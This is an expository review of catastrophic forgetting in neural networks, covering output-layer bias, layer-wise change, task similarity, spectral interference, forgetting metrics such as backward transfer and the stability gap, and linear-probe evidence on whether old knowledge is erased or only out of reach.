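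Suppose a network has learned cats and dogs, now trains only on ships and trucks, and gives each of the four classes a probability of 0.25. A ship image gives slopes of 0.25 for cat, 0.25 for dog, −0.75 for ship and 0.25 for truck. A truck image gives the same numbers with ship and truck exchanged. The slopes from the two images add up to 0.5 each for cat and dog and −0.5 each for ship and truck, so the scores of the old classes fall and those of the new classes rise. The downward push on the old classes weakens as their probabilities shrink but never reverses, because cat and dog are never the right answer during this stage. With one image from each of the four classes, the slopes for each class would add up to zero.

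This also affects photographs of cats. Each score includes a bias, which is the same for every image, so a change to it affects cat photographs too. The rest of the score is a weighted sum of hidden activations, and the push carries over to cat photographs to the extent that they activate the same hidden units as ships and trucks. The network can then label a cat as a ship even if its hidden layers still respond distinctively to cats.

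In this setting, which Van de Ven and colleagues call class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among the classes of all tasks without being told which task an image belongs to. In task-incremental learning, it is given the task and can use a separate set of outputs for each one. Kwapong compared separate outputs with two outputs shared by all tasks. Training on a second pair of MNIST digits lowered accuracy on the first pair by 1.3 percentage points on average with separate outputs and by 35 points with shared outputs.

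In one run with shared outputs, accuracy on the old digits fell from 99% to about 16% within tens of steps. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the network was giving most of them the opposite answer. Sharing two outputs among several tasks creates a harsher conflict than adding new outputs beside old ones, so these figures are indirect evidence about the bias towards recent classes. But they do confirm that the arrangement of the outputs alone can make forgetting many times worse.

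### Which layers change most

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for forgetting in the layers below the output. They split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each, and gave each task its own output layer on top of a shared network. When they compared each layer's activity before and after training on the second task, layers near the input had changed little and layers near the output had changed a lot. The result held for three standard image network designs.

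Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest layers during the second task, and the network still learned that task about as well as it did without freezing. In another experiment, they trained the network on both tasks in turn, then restored some layers to the weights they had after the first task. Restoring the highest layers brought back much of the accuracy on the first task, while restoring the lowest layers brought back much less. These results fit the idea that early layers detect edges and textures that many tasks can use, while later layers hold combinations that suit one task.

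Widening the networks made them more accurate, but the percentage of accuracy they lost hardly changed over a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights. This agrees with McCloskey and Cohen's finding for much smaller networks.

More recent evidence suggests that early layers are not always stable. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) tracked individual "features", directions in a layer's activity that represent particular patterns in the data. They trained a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, on five CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence. Features in the last layer examined grew weaker, as Ramasesh and colleagues' results would suggest, but features in two earlier layers grew stronger, so those layers were changing too. Masip and colleagues call this finding tentative because it comes from one small experiment. In a simplified model whose features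 were all known in advance, adding layers made forgetting worse, to some extent even when the two tasks shared no features.

### How similar the two tasks are

Ramasesh and colleagues initially got conflicting results on whether similarity between tasks reduces forgetting. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two objects, such as a ship and a truck, and then trained on another pair of classes. It forgot less when the new pair was objects than when it was animals. In another experiment, the network first learned two animals and two objects together. Training on two more objects then hurt its performance on the old objects more than on the old animals.

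The formula for the change in A's output accounts for both. The output changes only when there is an error on the new task and the two tasks overlap in hidden activity. Nearly identical tasks overlap a lot but leave little error to correct, while tasks that the network represents very differently produce a large error but overlap little. Forgetting should therefore peak in between. How differently the network represents two tasks depends on what it has already learned. Training only on objects doesn't require a network to separate objects from animals, so the animals still overlap with its old classes, whereas a network trained on both has already separated them.

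Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by blending the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. They also gave the network a third category, "other", filled with unrelated images during the first task. This encouraged the network to represent new material differently, and forgetting fell. Similarly, in Masip and colleagues' simplified model, tasks with separate sets of features interfered least, and tasks that activated the same features but used them differently interfered most. The experiment by Holton and colleagues described earlier is also consistent with this, since the networks confused two rules 30° apart but kept rules 180° apart separate.

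Other studies find no peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting of the first task rose steadily as the researchers replaced more of its classes in a later task. Forgetting in Ibrahim's circuits also rose steadily as the answers required by task B moved from identical to opposite. Ibrahim found no peak because both tasks used the same inputs, so the overlap was always high and only the conflict between the answers varied. The first result may have a similar explanation, if images from different classes of one collection share so many features that the tasks never became dissimilar enough for forgetting to fall again. "Similarity" is thus too coarse a measure on its own, because similar inputs and similar answers affect forgetting differently.

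### Where in the weights the two tasks collide

Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the interference between tasks in each layer's weight matrix. A matrix is a sum of simple parts called modes. Each mode responds to one pattern of incoming activity and produces one pattern of outgoing activity, with a strength called its singular value. In a matrix of random numbers, nearly all the singular values fall within a band predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory. Training pushes some of them out of the band. Kallel and colleagues call the modes outside the band the spectral edge and the rest the bulk.

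They trained three networks from scratch, each on four tasks in sequence. A small network learned robot-arm skills, the image network ResNet-18 learned four sets of 25 classes, and the language model GPT-2 learned English, mathematical text, computer code and German. After each stage they undid the part of the weight change that lay in the edge, and compared the effect with undoing the part in an equal number of random bulk modes. Undoing the edge part did far more damage to the task just learned. It also improved performance on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons, while undoing the bulk part restored much less. The weight changes that taught the network a new task were therefore largely the same ones that harmed its performance on earlier tasks.

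After four tasks, 97% of the first task's edge modes were still in the edge in the robot and image networks, and 81% were in GPT-2, but the matrix connected the edge's incoming patterns to its outgoing ones differently. Kallel and colleagues could also predict the interference by feeding the second task's data through the network at the end of the first task, without training on it. In the layers they examined most closely, the new inputs activated upper-edge modes, those with unusually large singular values, 6.3 to 7.3 times as strongly as bulk modes. A layer's gradient is built from its inputs and errors, so training then concentrated its changes in those modes. In one ResNet-18 layer, blocks of the matrix involving the upper edge made up 11% of the entries but received 39% of the squared weight change during the second task. This is a form of French's overlap, in which new examples use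 the same strong directions that old ones built.

Finally, they blocked all weight changes that involved the edge while the network learned later tasks. In ResNet-18, this cut forgetting from 54% to 28% of the original learning gain. Protecting an equal number of bulk directions cut it only to 51%. The new tasks ended with almost the same loss as in ordinary training. Forgetting fell by about a third in the robot network but only by about a tenth in GPT-2.

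So the edge accounts for part of the damage, and only a small part in the language model. Updates in the unprotected directions can still alter the activity that old tasks depend on. The experiments also held the input layers, biases and normalization settings fixed after the first task, so changes to these could not contribute to the forgetting measured. In a further test on a pretrained GPT-2, protecting the edge during fine-tuning reduced the rise in loss on the model's original kind of text from 0.31 to 0.24. The model still forgot the classification tasks learned along the way about as much as it did without protection.

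## How is forgetting measured?

The experiments described so far measure forgetting in many units, including sums answered correctly, points of accuracy, rises in loss and cycles of relearning. Most of these figures come from repeatedly testing one network on each of its tasks. Researchers differ in when they test, what information they give the network during the test, and how they combine the results into one number. Each of these choices can make the same network look much better or worse.

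### Learning curves

The basic record of forgetting is a learning curve. Researchers train a network on task A and then on task B, pausing at intervals to test it on A with the weights held fixed, and plot its test accuracy on A against the number of training steps. Accuracy on A rises while the network trains on A and falls once training on B begins. A second curve, for accuracy on B, shows how well the network learns B over the same steps.

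The drop is the accuracy on A lost by the end of training on B. The speed is how much training on B it took to cause that loss, and the floor is the level where the curve flattens out. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's arithmetic experiment, the drop was about 14 of the 16 ones sums, most of it within five passes, and the floor was about two sums.

Speeds of forgetting are comparable only when experiments count in the same units. An epoch was 16 examples for the arithmetic network, but it is 60,000 for a network trained on the full MNIST training set. The floor should be compared with chance, the accuracy of random guessing, though a network can also fall below chance, as Kwapong's did with shared outputs. Even a floor at chance doesn't prove that the network has lost everything it learned, since relearning speed and tests on the hidden layers can reveal knowledge that its answers don't show.

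Accuracy can also be slow to show forgetting. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the right one a probability of 0.99 before the switch to a new task and 0.6 a few steps later. Accuracy hasn't changed because the answer is still right, but the loss has risen from 0.01 to 0.51, and a little more training will make the answer wrong. A lenient scoring rule such as the best-match criterion delays the measured drop in the same way.

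One curve for a whole task can also average over parts that behave very differently. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a drone detector on three collections of thermal video in turn. The first collection shows drones of ordinary size, while 99.8% of the targets in the third are tiny or small. After ordinary training on the third collection, the detector had lost 90% of its original score on the first. They also tested each drone size separately and found that detection of large drones had fallen almost to zero within the first epoch.

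Nguyen and colleagues also compared the weights before and after this stage and found a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. Measuring how far the weights move is therefore a poor substitute for testing the network.

### The accuracy matrix

With more than two tasks, researchers usually test at the end of each stage and collect the results in an accuracy matrix, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished training on tasks 1 to $i$. Here is an example with three tasks, in percent:

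| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 92 | 94 | |
| After training on task 3 | 40 | 70 | 96 |

Each row is one moment in training, and each column is a coarse learning curve for one task. Testing more often adds rows, and with enough rows each column becomes a full learning curve.

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. For $T$ tasks,

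$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

which in the example is (40 + 70 + 96)/3, or 68.7.

Backward transfer compares each task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Task 1 fell from 90 to 40 and task 2 from 94 to 70, so backward transfer is (−50 − 24)/2, or −37. The last task doesn't count because no training came after it. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the network on earlier tasks.

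Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start instead from the best accuracy the network had on the task at any earlier stage:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

This gives (52 + 24)/2, or 38. The sign is the reverse of backward transfer's, so a larger number means more forgetting. The size is also one point larger, because accuracy on task 1 rose from 90 to 92 while the network was learning task 2. Chaudhry and colleagues count the loss of those two extra points, which averages to one point over the two tasks, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do not. The best earlier accuracy can't be lower than the accuracy just after learning, so the forgetting measure is never smaller than backward transfer with its sign flipped.

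Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the highest accuracy a task reached earlier in training. They defend this choice with a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. Their measure gives a forgetting of 0.3, the drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Backward transfer starts from the initial 0.7, so it would give a loss of 0.2 and leave out the improvement in the middle. However, the highest of several noisy test scores is partly luck. With more tests the maximum tends to rise, and so does the measured forgetting, even if the network behaves exactly as before.

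A measure's name does not reliably indicate its formula. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, credit their "average forgetting" to Chaudhry and colleagues but calculate it from the accuracy just after learning each task, so it equals backward transfer with the sign flipped. Nguyen and colleagues report a "Forgetting Measure" of −0.605 for their drone detector, where the minus sign indicates a loss.

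Average accuracy equals the mean accuracy just after learning each task plus $(T-1)/T$ times backward transfer. In the example, the network scored 90, 94 and 96 just after learning each task, a mean of 93.3. Adding two-thirds of −37, which is −24.7, again gives an average accuracy of 68.7. Average accuracy can therefore be low because a network forgot a great deal or because it never learned the tasks well.

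Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on a task the network has not trained on yet. It uses the empty cells just above the diagonal. If the network scored 55 on task 2 and 60 on task 3 just before training on each, and an untrained network scored 50 on both, forward transfer would be (5 + 10)/2, or 7.5.

### What to compare a score with

The 40% accuracy on task 1 has to be compared with random guessing. It is worse than guessing if the task has two possible answers, but four times as accurate as guessing if the task has ten, in which case the network has retained some of what it learned.

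A second reference is single-task accuracy, the score of the same network trained on that task alone. It shows how hard the task is for a network of that design. The accuracies on the matrix's diagonal, measured just after each task is learned, are similar to single-task accuracy but not identical, because a network trained on a sequence starts each new task from the weights it learned on earlier ones.

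The most informative baseline is usually joint training, in which a network trains on all the tasks interleaved. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared joint and sequential training on 20 tasks made from MNIST digits. Each task rotated the digits by a different fixed angle and had 1,000 training examples.

| Passes through each task's data | Joint training: average accuracy | Sequential: average accuracy | Sequential: backward transfer | Sequential: mean accuracy just after learning |
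|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.43 | −0.40 | 0.81 |

After one pass, backward transfer is only −0.08, but average accuracy is 0.30 below the joint baseline, mostly because the network learned the tasks poorly in the first place. With five passes, the sequential network learned each task nearly as well as the joint one, then lost about half of that accuracy. Backward transfer alone would show forgetting getting five times worse but not the improvement in learning, and average accuracy alone would show a slow decline.

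A method can also have zero forgetting and still perform poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network for each task, with a twentieth of the hidden units. The networks could not interfere with each other, so backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 0.56 to 0.67.

A method can beat joint training, although researchers often call joint training an "upper bound", as Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) do in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, which adjusts each update so that it does not raise the loss on a few stored old examples, reached 0.86 after one pass, against 0.83 for joint training. Neither network was near its best after so little training.

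Chaudhry and colleagues also use the joint baseline to measure a network's inability to learn new tasks, which they call intransigence. It is the joint network's accuracy on a task minus the sequential network's accuracy just after learning that task. If a joint network scored 97 on task 3 in the example above, intransigence for that task would be 1. A negative value means that the earlier tasks helped. When training the joint network takes a great deal of computation, Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximation.

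The drone study lacks a reference for comparison. While training the detector on the second collection, Nguyen and colleagues penalised it when its outputs moved away from those of a frozen earlier copy, a technique called knowledge distillation. The detector kept 95% of its score on the first collection. But they did not repeat this stage without the penalty, and they acknowledge that the result could be due to either the penalty or the similarity of the two collections.

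### Task-, domain- and class-incremental testing

Researchers can also test the same tasks in different ways, depending on what they tell the network. In Split MNIST, for example, the network learns the digits 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on. After all five tasks, the researchers show it a handwritten 3:

| Type of test | Question put to the network | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This digit is a 2 or a 3. Which is it? | 50% |
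| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 10% |

In domain-incremental testing, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and nobody tells the network which task an input comes from. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is of this type because the detector always looks for drones and only the footage changes.

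The same amount of forgetting can produce different scores depending on the test. Suppose a network has completely forgotten the first four of five tasks but still performs the last one perfectly. In a task-incremental test, it guesses on the first four tasks and scores (4 × 50 + 100)/5, or 60%. In a class-incremental test, it labels every image an 8 or a 9, gets all the earlier digits wrong, and scores 20%.

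Chaudhry and colleagues call the two tests "multi-head" and "single-head" and argue for the harder, single-head one. In practice there may be nobody to say which task an image belongs to, and naming the task can reveal much of the answer. If a task contained only one class, naming the task would give the answer.

Task-incremental testing suits problems where it is obvious which task is being performed. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of learning the piano and then the violin. They point out that using a separate network for each task would prevent forgetting entirely in this setting. It is therefore more useful to measure whether a shared network does better than separate ones with the same resources.

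A method that works in one type of test can fail in another. Van de Ven and colleagues report that parameter regularization, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, has done well in task- and domain-incremental tests but often struggles in class-incremental ones. If a network trains on one pair of digits at a time, with 3 and 8 in different pairs, it gets no direct practice at telling those two apart, and protecting old weights doesn't supply that practice.

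Vahedifar and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each task, the method estimates how much every filter in an image network contributes to accuracy, then freezes the most important filters. It beat the next best method that stores no old data by 2.88% in class-incremental testing and by 6.46% in task-incremental testing. The lead may be smaller in class-incremental testing because freezing protects what the network learned within each task but does little to help it separate classes from different tasks.

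The number of tasks also affects the score. Vahedifar and colleagues' method averaged 41.3% in class-incremental testing when they divided the thousand classes into 10 tasks, 34.2% with 20 tasks and 25.6% with 50. In each case the network must choose among all thousand classes by the end of training, so the decline comes from dividing the training data into more tasks. Task-incremental scores are biased in the opposite direction, because the network chooses among 100 classes at a time with 10 tasks but only 20 with 50 tasks, which raises chance accuracy from 1% to 5%. Scores from papers that use the same photographs but different numbers of tasks are therefore not comparable.

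### Old and new tasks on the same plot

Average accuracy gives every task the same weight, so it can't distinguish a network that forgot from one that never learned. In an extreme example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the reverse scores.

Failure to learn a new task is easier to miss in a long sequence, where the newest task has little effect on average accuracy. If a network scores 95% on each of nine old tasks and 50% on a new task with two equally common classes, its average accuracy is 90.5%, even though it does no better than guessing on the new task. Backward transfer doesn't reveal the failure either, because it leaves out the last task.

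An older way of reporting results avoids this problem by plotting performance on the old and new tasks against each other. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, trained networks on an old task until their error on held-out examples had not improved for 100 epochs, then trained them on a new one. After every pass through the new data, they recorded the test error on both tasks. They repeated this with 25 random choices of settings per method and drew a curve showing the lowest new-task error reached at each level of old-task error. A curve closer to the lower left corner is better. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much old-task performance one is willing to give up.

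"An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks" compared eight methods, four kinds of hidden unit each trained with and without dropout, on three pairs of tasks. In the first pair, the network classified MNIST digits and then the same digits with their pixels shuffled. In the second, it classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, first for one product category and then for another. The third pair combined the reviews with a two-class version of MNIST. Every kind of hidden unit did better with dropout than without it on all three pairs, but the ranking of the hidden units changed from pair to pair.

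The curves overstate what a developer without access to the old data could achieve. Goodfellow and colleagues used test error to pick the best points from all 25 settings and every moment of training. They also used held-out examples of the old task to decide when to stop training on the new one. Both steps require data from the old task.

### The stability gap

The summary numbers above can miss what happens between tests. De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks often collapsed just after a switch to a new task and then partly recovered, a pattern they call the stability gap.

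In their main experiments, De Lange and colleagues used replay, in which each batch mixes new examples with stored old ones. On a class-incremental benchmark of 100 classes of photographs split into 20 tasks, average accuracy at the end of training was 32.9%. They also took the lowest accuracy each old task had reached since the network learned it, and averaged these minimums. The average was 0.5%, so accuracy on almost every old task had fallen to nearly zero at some point.

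They also define worst-case accuracy, which combines this minimum with accuracy on the current task. After $k$ tasks,

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{k}\,A_{\text{current}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\text{min-ACC}$$

It was 4.1% in the same experiment. The gap is so brief that the measured minimum depends on how often the network is tested. Testing every 1,000 updates gave an average minimum of 3.6%, seven times the figure from testing after every update. The minimum of thousands of noisy tests is biased downwards, but noise can't explain a fall from around 33% to below 1%.

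The gap grows when consecutive tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues built sequences of three tasks from MNIST, rotating the digits further for each task. As the rotation between tasks increased from 10° to 80°, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues trace the collapse in performance on task A to the size of the gradients when training switches to the new task. A's gradient is close to zero when training on A ends, so the stored examples from A barely affect the first few steps after the switch. Once A's loss has risen, its gradient grows and the network relearns what it has just lost. The researchers measured gradients close to zero from the stored examples in the first steps, which fits this explanation. Their account doesn't fully explain the result for Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which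 had large corrective gradients at the switch but still showed a bigger collapse than plain replay.

A shortage of old data isn't the cause. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, trained networks on the digits 0 and 1, then on 0 to 3 together, and so on, with all the old data available throughout. They compared plain gradient descent with two common variants. Momentum adds a running average of recent gradients to each step, and Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. Their own variant temporarily scales up the network's weights when its answers become uncertain. The table gives average final accuracy and the average minimum, in percent:

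| Training method | Split MNIST: final | Split MNIST: minimum | Split CIFAR-10: final | Split CIFAR-10: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 99.0 | 95.9 | 89.5 | 68.7 |
| Momentum | 99.0 | 72.5 | 89.4 | 52.8 |
| Adam | 99.1 | 71.0 | 90.3 | 63.5 |
| Uncertainty scaling | 99.0 | 97.6 | 90.6 | 79.5 |

On Split MNIST, plain gradient descent and Adam end with nearly the same accuracy, but plain gradient descent's minimum accuracy is more than 26 points higher. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues think this is because momentum carries the weights too far when the data change abruptly. On a harder set of photographs, plain gradient descent's average minimum was about 28%, the same as Adam's, and its final accuracy was four points lower.

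The gap was largest at the first switch, where the number of classes doubled, and smaller later, so an average over all the switches understates the worst one. A small gap doesn't always mean that a method works well. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues tested two cut-down versions of their method, and both had small gaps mainly because they learned the new digits poorly.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in networks that learn by trial and error from rewards. The networks learned three versions of a simple balancing problem, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, with their inputs transformed differently in each. Every update drew equally on all the tasks introduced so far. Pusch and colleagues tested the networks every 15 steps early in each task. With all four learning algorithms, performance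 on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then recovered partly or completely.

They also tested networks with weights on a straight line between the weights before and after each new task. For two of the four algorithms, these in-between networks did about as well on the first task as the networks at either end. For these two, the weights could therefore have changed without a collapse in first-task performance, but ordinary training took a different path.

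The stability gap matters for a system that keeps working while it learns, such as a robot. If a developer instead trains a copy in private and releases only the finished version, users never see the collapse in performance. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who could influence the incoming data might trigger such drops on purpose.

### When measures disagree

Researchers can test the same networks on the same tasks and reach different conclusions if they use different measures. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four training methods, adding RMSProp, which uses Adam's separate step sizes without momentum. Their networks learned to recognise handwritten ones and twos, then threes and fours, and then repeated both pairs in the same order. A network moved to the next pair once its running accuracy had stayed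 at 90% for five steps in a row.

Ashley and colleagues measured forgetting in four ways. Retention is accuracy on the first pair of digits after the network has mastered the second. Relearning is the number of steps the network needed to master the first pair originally, divided by the number it needed the second time (a form of what psychologists call savings). Activation overlap is French's measure, with a dot product in place of the minimum. Pairwise interference is the change in error on one example after a training step on another. Their rankings, where 1 means the least forgetting, were:

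| Measure | Plain gradient descent | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 2 | 3 (tied) | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| Relearning | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 3 | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | 1 | 3 (tied) | 2 | 3 (tied) |

Momentum ties for best on one measure and for worst on two others. RMSProp kept the most accuracy despite a high activation overlap, so overlap alone does not determine forgetting. This agrees with the single-step formula, in which the damage also depends on the error on the new example.

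Relearning and retention can rank methods differently because a relearning ratio favors methods that were slow to learn at first. Plain gradient descent needed 106 steps on average to master the first pair of digits and 52 to master it again, while RMSProp needed 60 and then 49. RMSProp was slightly faster the second time, but it ranks lower on relearning because it had also been faster the first time. Adam took 83 steps to learn the digits and 136 to relearn them.

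Retention, too, has a weakness, because it cannot distinguish between methods that all forget nearly everything. When Ashley and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes, all four methods kept less than 0.1% accuracy on the first pair of classes. The relearning ratio still distinguished between them, and it again ranked plain gradient descent first and Adam last.

The ranking changed more sharply on a problem with no separate tasks, in which a network learned to predict how long a simulated car would take to rock its way up a hill. By pairwise interference, Adam was tied for best and plain gradient descent was worst. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting at least both retention and relearning, and using pairwise interference where there are no distinct tasks. They also advise against Adam where forgetting is likely, since it did badly on most of their measures. Their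 networks had only one or two hidden layers, and the advice may not hold for larger ones, given Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues' mixed results on harder photographs.

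## Is the old knowledge erased or only out of reach?

A network that gives wrong answers on an old task may have lost the information it needs, or it may still hold that information in a form its output layer no longer reads correctly. Accuracy looks the same in both cases. The difference matters because a small correction might recover information the network still holds, whereas the network has to relearn erased information from the original data.

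### Savings

The oldest test of whether forgotten material is still in memory comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s. Even when he could no longer recite a list, he usually relearned it in less time than it had first taken. He used the share of time saved, called savings, to measure what was left in memory. A list that took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second has savings of 40%.

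A network's original learning time is a poor baseline, because practice on one set of sums may speed up the learning of any other. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore compared how fast a network learned old and new sums. They repeated their arithmetic experiment, 80 epochs in all, and then trained the network on 15 ones and 15 threes mixed together. If training on the twos had erased the ones, the network should have learned both halves at the same rate.

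When retraining began, the network answered 12.5% of the ones correctly. It answered 86.3% correctly after three epochs and 97.5% after five. This jump alone is not evidence that the ones had survived, because the threes improved about as fast over those five epochs. Eighty epochs of addition had probably prepared the network to learn any similar sum quickly. The evidence for savings is that the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes over the first 25 epochs of retraining, averaged across ten runs. A control network that started from random weights learned the ones and the threes equally well, so the ones were not simply easier.

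They also tested a model that reads words aloud. Twenty trials on PINT made its pronunciation of TINT worse, and two trials on TINT then brought the error below its original level. The repair was quick, but without an unfamiliar word for comparison, the result doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge of TINT had survived.

Savings do not always appear. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, warned that later work had found forgetting that was not "shallow" in this way. He also described rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, so they showed no savings. Rats that had first learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. Networks that Ashley and colleagues trained with Adam needed more steps to relearn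 their first digits than to learn them originally. This does not prove erasure either, since a network can also relearn slowly because training has made it worse at learning anything.

### Linear probes

Unlike measuring savings, using a linear probe doesn't change the network under test. The researcher freezes every weight, feeds the old task's training examples through the network and records the activity of a hidden layer. The researcher then trains a new output layer, which computes only weighted sums of these activities, to predict the correct labels. Its accuracy on the old task's test examples shows how well a simple classifier can tell the old classes apart using the hidden layer.

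Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, explain why a probe's accuracy can differ from ordinary accuracy. Suppose later training only shuffled the order of the hidden units. The old output layer would multiply each activity by the wrong weight and give useless answers, but no information would be lost, and a probe could still recover it all.

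They trained image networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes. Each task had its own output layer. The table gives accuracy on the first task, in percent:

| Network and training | Just after task 1 | After task 10 | Probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, sequential training | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Four times as wide, sequential training | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
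| Standard width, knowledge distillation | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |

The probe recovered most of the accuracy that the standard network had apparently lost. As Ramasesh and colleagues had found, the wider network forgot just as much as the standard one when measured by ordinary accuracy, but the probe scored almost six points higher on the wider network.

Davari and colleagues also repeated Ramasesh and colleagues' experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks. Training on the second task cut accuracy on the first from about 85% to 64%. The accuracy of a probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and that of probes on the earlier blocks rose or fell by little more than a point. Ramasesh and colleagues had measured a similarity of only 0.22 between the last block's activity before and after the second task, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern apart from rotation and scaling. A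 layer's activity can therefore change greatly and still separate the old classes.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call forgetting at the output layer "shallow" and forgetting in the hidden features "deep". The gap between the two was much larger when all tasks shared one output layer than when each had its own. This is consistent with the output layer's bias towards recent classes, which hardly affects a network with a separate output layer for each task.

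### What a probe cannot show

A probe is trained on labelled examples of the old task, so some of its accuracy comes from that training, combined with general features such as edges and textures that the network might have learned from any photographs.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, propose comparing each drop in accuracy with the amount gained by training on the task. Suppose a probe scores 60% before the network trains on a task, 80% just after and 70% at the end, while the network's own accuracy goes from 10% to 80% and then to 45%. Each has lost half of what training on the task added, even though the raw drops of 10 points for the probe and 35 for the network make the features seem to have survived much better.

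Probe results also depend on how many examples the probe is given. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of networks on two halves of the MNIST digits in opposite orders, then trained all of them on every digit. With 50 labelled examples per digit, probes scored 0.58 percentage points higher on average for one order than for the other. With 500, the difference was 0.09 points. The effect is small and the task is easy, but the result suggests that a probe with plenty of data can make up for features that have become harder to use.

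Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, studied forgetting in individual features rather than whole classes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. After training on a new task, many of the features that images from an old task had activated were no longer active. They then fitted a linear map from the layer's new activity back to its old activity, and many of these features became active again. A more flexible, nonlinear map gave no significant further gain. The recovery weakened as they added more tasks, so some of the loss went beyond a simple rearrangement of the layer's activity. Their count of permanently lost features is also conservative, because they call a feature "decodable" if a classifier can predict its presence with any success.

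### The accessibility-collapse experiment

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, make the boldest claim that forgetting is a failure of access. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with no protection against forgetting, and accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to exactly zero. They then trained a new output layer on the first task's data, keeping the rest of the network frozen, and accuracy recovered to 41.5%, about three-quarters of the original.

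Guessing among the first task's ten classes would give 10%. A score of zero therefore suggests that the network was assigning all of these images to classes from later tasks, as the output bias would lead one to expect. Probes at different depths gave these scores on the first task, in percent:

| Layers probed | Just after task 1 | After task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the input) | 64.5 | 66.7 |
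| Block 2 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Block 3 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| Block 4 | 61.6 | 46.8 |

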